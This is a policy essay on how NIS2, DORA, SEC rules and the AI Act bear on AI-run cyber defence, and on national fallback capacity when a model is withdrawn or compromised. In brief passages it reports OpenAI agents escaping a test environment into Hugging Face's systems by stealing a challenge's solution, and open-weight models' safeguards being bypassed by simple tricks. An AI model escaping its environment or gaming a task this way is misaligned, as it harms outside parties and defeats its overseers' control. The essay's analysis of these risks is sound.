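The EU's NIS2 directive sets minimum security standards for hospitals, energy networks and other critical services. It requires managers to take training so that they can assess security risks, and it requires national law to make it possible to hold them liable (EUR-Lex, 2022). For the most important organisations, called essential entities, each country must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

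Regulators can bar a chief executive without any conviction, as Constantin (2026) writes in *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star*, but only after earlier orders have failed and the organisation has missed a further deadline. The regulator then asks the relevant body or court for a temporary ban, which ends once the organisation complies.

A board could apparently satisfy NIS2's governance article by approving and overseeing a policy that lets an AI patch every server without asking anyone. The article requires the board to approve the security measures but doesn't mention approving individual actions.

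NIS2 takes effect through national laws, many of which are late. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the European Commission has taken Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court for missing the October 2024 deadline by more than 20 months. Ireland expects to finish by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the form of managers' liability depends on national law, so their exposure also varies by country. Poland's amended law has applied since April, but Rzeczpospolita's *Cyberbezpieczeństwo* (2026) describes the extent of board liability as still unclear in November. The directive doesn't define "management body", but Irish guidance described in Inside Privacy's *Irish NCSC Issues Cyber Governance Guidance for Management Boards* takes the term to mean those who effectively run the organisation.

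DORA, which has applied since January 2025, requires more of boards. They bear "the ultimate responsibility" for technology risk, set the budget for managing it and must keep their own knowledge up to date. A firm may pay someone else to check its compliance or report its incidents, but it remains fully responsible for both.

DORA also expressly allows automated mechanisms that isolate systems during an attack. Managers have to approve the process for changing systems. Each change needs approval too, but the law doesn't require a person to give it, so regulators may eventually have to decide whether an AI can.

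US securities law mainly governs what companies tell investors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted rules that give a listed company four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must also describe in its annual report how the board oversees cyber risk and what role managers play. The rules don't specify how a company must organise its defence, so one that left nearly all its security work to AI could comply by describing that arrangement accurately.

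The AI Act comes closest to requiring that people watch a machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* summarises it as requiring the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene or halt them. A system that acts without approval can still meet this requirement. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, the Act generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European legislators haven't set a similar requirement for cyber defence.

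The oversight duty may not apply to most AI defenders. The Act counts safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

### Uber and SolarWinds

Two American cases made security chiefs fear that they would be held personally responsible for their employers' breaches. Both cases concerned what a security chief had disclosed or concealed, not whether accepting a particular risk had been reasonable.

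In 2016, hackers copied data on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through the company's bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

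The SEC's case against SolarWinds ended without a ruling on whether the company's security chief, Timothy Brown, had done anything wrong. The case followed the discovery in December 2020 that hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A court threw out most of the claims in July 2024 but let a narrow set of fraud claims proceed against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

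On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped its remaining claims. It said in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. According to *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (Sakowitz, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2025), the SEC can't bring the same claims again because the dismissal covers all the conduct it had alleged up to that date.

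These cases give security chiefs good reason to be honest with regulators and keep records of their advice, but they are weak evidence that companies will always need a human security chief. If an AI had written SolarWinds' public description of its security, the SEC could still have sued the company, and perhaps whoever approved the text.

### The argument from accountability

A breach in July 2026 shows why people want someone to answer for what an AI does. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Happe and colleagues attribute the breach to a kind of cheating, in which an agent stole the solution to a hacking challenge instead of solving it. Constantin reports that 15 US states then told OpenAI to preserve evidence. A court can make OpenAI explain itself, pay compensation or change its procedures, whereas punishing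 the agents would have made no sense.

Accountability may also improve decisions before anything goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people who expect to justify a decision behave differently from a system that optimises a measure. Happe and colleagues compare an AI to an agent acting for an employer, so whoever delegates a task stays responsible for what the AI could foreseeably do. On this view, the hospital couldn't excuse a ruined archive by saying nobody had approved the command.

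This is a good argument for keeping accountable people, but a much weaker one for keeping cybersecurity roles. The responsible party can be a company, and the people who answer for it can be directors with no security title. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires every director to be a natural person whatever the business does, so those boards will stay human even if their companies employ nobody in security.

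Accepting risks may also take very little time. If 200 risks a year exceed the hospital's tolerance and each decision takes half an hour, the risk owners need 100 hours in total, or less than three working weeks. If AI uncovered ten times as many of these risks, deciding on them one by one would take 1,000 hours. The hospital could shorten this by deciding on whole groups at once, such as all scanners that no longer receive patches.

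### A signature without control

A company can also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what the machine did. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, she argues, blame fell mainly on operators who had shared control with automated systems.

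The hospital's duty manager would be in this position if she had to sign for every action its AI defender took overnight, with 30 seconds for each and no authority to switch it off. If a ward lost its computers, her name would be on the form even though signing it had done nothing to prevent the failure.

Sullivan is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because the jury found that he had taken part in the concealment himself.

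A risk owner has real control if she can delay a launch, pay for a replacement or demand a second estimate, even if she approves nearly everything. An outsider could test this by finding out whether her refusal does anything more than send the form to another manager who will sign. NIS2 requires countries to ensure that the people who represent an essential entity have the power to make it comply and can be held liable if they don't. Making the board liable also makes it harder to leave the blame with the staff who were on duty.

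Legislators could remove the need for an accountable person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* acknowledges that its argument depends on current law and that a country could choose different laws. A government could do this without giving AI legal personhood, by ruling that any company running an approved AI defender has met its security duties. Managers would then have little to decide except which defender to buy.

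### Suppliers, insurers and certificates

Software contracts usually limit how much a supplier must pay when its product fails. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. A hospital would have less reason to employ people to check a supplier's AI if the supplier paid for every loss the AI caused.

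New EU rules give people injured by defective software a stronger claim against the product's maker. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they also cover defects due to missing security updates. Under these rules, a patient could claim compensation, but the hospital couldn't recover its lost income.

Fault is harder to assign when several companies contribute to one AI defender. In a thought experiment from Happe and colleagues, a toolmaker builds in the best available safeguards, and later someone swaps in a stronger model that gets around them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that everyone who causally contributes to a harm should by default bear full responsibility, whatever they intended. But Happe and colleagues think it would be hard to justify blaming the toolmaker for something it couldn't have foreseen. A hospital that buys such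 a product should specify in the contract who is responsible for a change of model.

Greater supplier liability would move some human work to suppliers, who would want to test their defenders more carefully. One team could do this testing for thousands of hospitals, so the total number of people would probably fall. Customers would still have their legal duties. Under DORA, financial firms remain responsible for checks they outsource, and NIS2 requires organisations to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier.

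Insurance can also cover part of the loss. Because the hospital couldn't survive the $3 million outage, it might pay $75,000 to insure against it, even though its expected loss is only $60,000. The insurer would then influence how much human review the hospital keeps. If claims showed that automatic patching caused smaller losses than waiting for human approval, the insurer could charge more to hospitals that still required approval.

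This works only if the insured hospitals don't all fail together. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 2 percent chance of a $3 million outage, the insurer can expect 20 claims, costing $60 million, and will rarely pay more than $100 million. If they all rely on one AI defender that has a 2 percent chance of failing everywhere at once, the average cost is the same, but a failure costs $3 billion. Insurers would probably exclude such failures from their policies, leaving hospitals to bear the risk themselves. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required exclusions for the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks since 2023.

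Certification could spare the board some of its own checking. NIS2 lets countries require certified products, and the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures* describes a proposal that would let organisations get certified themselves to make compliance easier. Under the existing directive, regulators must consider certification when they choose a penalty, along with the seriousness of the failure and any negligence. A certificate is therefore useful evidence in the hospital's favour, but it doesn't give it immunity.

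A certificate for one version of a model is also poor evidence about the version that replaces it. Someone would have to test every new version, and the certifier could use AI for much of that. The board would still have to choose a supplier and decide what to do about the risks that nobody will insure. It would need advice from someone other than the supplier, but it could hire an adviser for a few days a year instead of employing a security chief.

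## Keeping national defensive capacity

In an ordinary year, a hospital with a good AI defender may need only a few days of outside advice. If one attack hits hundreds of hospitals, water companies and councils in the same week, they will all want the same advisers. The state then has to help, so a country needs some defensive capacity that no single organisation has much reason to pay for.

### What the state has to do

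In a major incident the state has six jobs, and each needs a different mixture of people, AI models, computing power and legal authority:

| Job | People | AI models | Computing power | Legal authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn | A few, to decide what to publish | Essential for finding weak systems quickly | A lot, to scan a whole country | Permission to test other people's systems |
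| Coordinate | Officials whom the victims trust | Helpful for combining reports | Little | Power to decide who gets help first |
| Repair critical systems | Many, often on site | Essential for writing fixes quickly | Moderate | Permission to enter and change private systems |
| Attribute the attack | Intelligence analysts | Helpful for sorting evidence | Moderate | Power to intercept messages and demand records |
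| Respond | Ministers, police, diplomats and the military | Helpful for planning | Moderate | Essential for arrests, sanctions or counterattacks |
| Carry on without the usual AI | Many, unless a backup model is ready | A second model | A lot, if the backup runs at home | Power to ration scarce help |

AI has the clearest advantage in warning. Suppose a government wants to know which of 20,000 important organisations an AI could break into. Testing them all would cost about $3.4 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on the Zero Energy range, and would take around 13 days with 1,000 copies running at once. Real networks are larger than the range, so the true figures would be higher. But if a human expert spent a week on each organisation, the work would take 400 people a year. The government would still need either a law authorising the tests or the owners' consent, because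 testing can break live systems.

Attributing cyberattacks may become harder as AI models spread. In 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. It could do this partly because the attackers were using its service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no supplier would have had records of what they did. Intelligence agencies would then have to rely more on their own sources, including human ones.

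### A model that can be switched off

A country can lose access to an AI system because of another government's decision, as happened in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those working in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and on 1 July Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

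Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that another government can now revoke it within days. Attackers can still use open-weight models, or closed ones through ordinary accounts. A country could therefore lose its best defensive AI while attackers kept models nearly as good.

Few countries could afford the obvious remedy, which is to build their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

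Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several cheaper measures instead:

- Organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, plus an open-weight model, and regularly practise switching between them.
- The country should store copies of open-weight models and own enough computers to run them, which would cost somewhere between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
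- Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, including published criteria for restrictions and exemptions for allies.
- Small countries should pool their computing power.
- Each country should train and keep people who can test and operate the models, and should go on paying for patching and other basic security.

The June episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw a model, but weaker evidence that this harms defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop mid-task, but no break-in that succeeded because of the withdrawal. Fable was back within three weeks, and the order covered only one company. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. That seems right, and a later order might cover every American supplier.

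Guarantees are probably the weakest of the remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point out that Europe built its own Galileo satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because no assurance of access to GPS was fully credible. A stored copy of a model is more dependable than a guarantee. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and there were reports in July that the US government was considering restrictions on them, so a country that wants this protection should download copies before it needs them.

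### How good is the fallback?

Whether an open-weight model is an adequate replacement depends on how far it trails the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released the month before. It performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks, and was comparable to one released almost seven months earlier on cyber ranges. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later tested a newer model, GLM-5.3, on different benchmarks, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

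AISI's earlier estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of what a country would lose. A model that is m months behind can complete tasks that are

2^(−m/4.7)

times as long as those the frontier model can complete. A lag of four months gives 55 percent, and seven months gives 36 percent. That would be tolerable for much of defence. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting logs, writing detection rules, ranking patches and reviewing code don't require the best model.

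But even a short lag can determine whether a model can do a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, less than five months later, always did. The fallback can also be much weaker at one skill than the average lag suggests. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-writing tasks in July. It scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. It never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

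Attackers can download these models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, so they have an interest in making open ones look dangerous. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI got a similarly worrying result in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page.

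So a country that falls back on open-weight models will be roughly level with criminals who use the same ones, but months behind a hostile state with its own frontier model. A complete withdrawal like the one in June also cuts off attackers who were using the model through ordinary accounts, which reduces the harm somewhat.

### What officials have seen and what they expect

On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a rare joint statement. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises it as a warning that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months. The agencies had already seen AI make intrusions more efficient, but their main claim was a forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months".

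NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* rates it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, Martin reports. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a probability of 80 to 90 percent. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. In June, the agency forecast that attackers would "likely" (55 to 75 percent) use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

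None of these forecasts involves attackers with new aims. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

On 3 November, the NCSC said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found. On 24 November, it said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI for break-ins they would previously have attempted by hand. Alternatively, the agency may have received more reports between the two dates.

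The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model carry out an attack by itself. Defenders had designed these frameworks for authorised testing. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Attackers ran the frameworks on cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The activity was also easy to detect, although future tools may be harder to detect.

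This observed rise has no published count. The best available figure comes from Computer Weekly, which reports that the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers from January to May 2026, but doesn't report how many involved AI.

The NCSC returned to forecasting in its response to the Zero Energy results on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the agency's basic standards. The NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It told organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

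The agency also expects open-weight models to match this capability during 2027. That fits AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, which would end between mid-March and mid-June because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. A government that wants trained reservists or a working backup by then has to start preparing them now.

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in the summer that AI doesn't yet give attackers a way into systems with sound basic security. The attacks the NCSC has seen still support this claim, but the Zero Energy results suggest it won't remain true for long.

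### A large workforce or a small core

A state can prepare by employing many skilled people. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, sends regional advisers to hospitals and utilities and scans organisations' internet-facing systems for free. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. The cuts were a political decision, so they aren't evidence that AI had made those people unnecessary. But a government can evidently lose a workforce almost as abruptly as it can lose access to a model, and rebuilding one takes much longer.

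Estonia relies partly on volunteers for cyber defence. After cyberattacks disrupted its banks, news sites and government in 2007, it set up a cyber unit in its Defence League, a voluntary military organisation. The members have ordinary jobs, often in IT, and train together for emergencies. This is much cheaper than employing them full-time, and their jobs keep them in practice, at least until AI takes over the hands-on work.

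A reserve can also have fewer people available than it has members. In a national emergency, a bank under attack will want to keep the engineer who has volunteered to defend hospitals. If employers keep half the members, a reserve of 500 can send out only 250.

In 2025 the European Union gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million over three years to hire a reserve of private firms that governments can call on after a serious incident. These firms may well use the same AI models as the organisations they are meant to help, so their contracts should require them to show that they can work without their usual model.

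Britain has military cyber reservists, but its newest spending is on AI for a small core of experts. Project DROMOS, which uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in government networks, was planned as a four-week pilot. According to Martin, the government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The NCSC now plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, alongside Cyber Shield's agents.

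The core is probably better for warning, because one team with good models can examine thousands of networks. It can also evaluate, contain and operate whatever models the country can get, which Woodward and Rogoyski think is what dependent countries need most. But it depends on continued access to those models, which they note Britain can't buy on its own. A small core also can't be in 300 hospitals at once, so a reserve is more useful for repairs, even if its members are less expert.

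### Why someone may still have to be on site

In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service. They handed over the decryption key six days later without payment, but the health service still needed until September to restore nearly all its servers and applications, with help from soldiers. Better AI would have sped up some of this work by writing better decryption software or working out which systems to restore first. People would still have had to plug cables into computers that were no longer on the network.

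Poorly resourced organisations have more machines of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems and face better-equipped attackers but can't use defensive AI themselves. A council might still keep its housing records on a 15-year-old server that no modern security product supports. The NCSC's December advice is to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. A person has to find each machine, learn who depends on it and arrange for them to work without it.

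At a water company, staff may also have to check a tank or turn a valve by hand, in case an intruder has faked the readings.

Money could solve much of this, for example by paying to move the council's records to a hosted service. But the organisations with the oldest equipment tend to be the least able to afford to replace it. The NCSC warned in May 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that can keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that can't.

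The person on site doesn't have to be a security specialist. A technician who knows the building can follow instructions from a remote expert or an AI, and ten small councils could share one. The technician needs keys, permission to disconnect systems, and some idea of how that will affect the public.

### A thousand organisations lose the same model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals, utilities and councils in one country use the same AI defender, and a government orders its supplier to switch it off. Each organisation employs one analyst and gets 200 alerts a day that the AI used to handle. If a person needs ten minutes per alert, that is 33 hours of work a day, enough for 4.4 analysts working seven-and-a-half-hour shifts. Each organisation therefore needs 3.4 more analysts, and the country needs about 3,400.

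A reserve of 500 could fill the gap at only about 145 organisations, even if every member turned up. Somebody with legal authority would have to choose which ones. Employing 3,400 more analysts permanently would solve the problem, but it would cost around $510 million a year at $150,000 each, and the analysts would have little to do until the AI failed.

A backup model does much better in this scenario. Suppose an open-weight model can safely deal with 80 percent of the alerts. One analyst could handle the remaining 40 in less than seven hours. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. If 64 chips could serve 50 organisations, the country would need 1,280 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the backup would cost about $38 million to $64 million to build, plus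 the cost of electricity and staff.

This works only if the organisations can switch to the backup, which needs access to their logs, permission to act and someone who has practised the switch. If half of them have never practised, the country is still short of about 1,700 people, more than three times the size of the reserve. Sizing the backup for ordinary failures would also be a mistake. If each organisation lost its AI for one week a year at random, about 19 would need the backup in a typical week. A service built for 40 would almost always be enough for that, but it would cover only 4 percent of the organisations on that Friday.

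The supplier might instead have to switch the defender off because an attacker has taken control of it. Switching to a second model wouldn't be enough, because the first had permission to change every machine and nobody could be sure what it had done. If each organisation had to wipe and reinstall 2,000 computers by hand, at 15 minutes each, the country would need 500,000 hours of work, or 5,000 people working eight hours a day for 12 or 13 days. Security experts would have to prepare a clean version of the software and check samples of the result, but soldiers, students and office staff could do most of the reinstalling.
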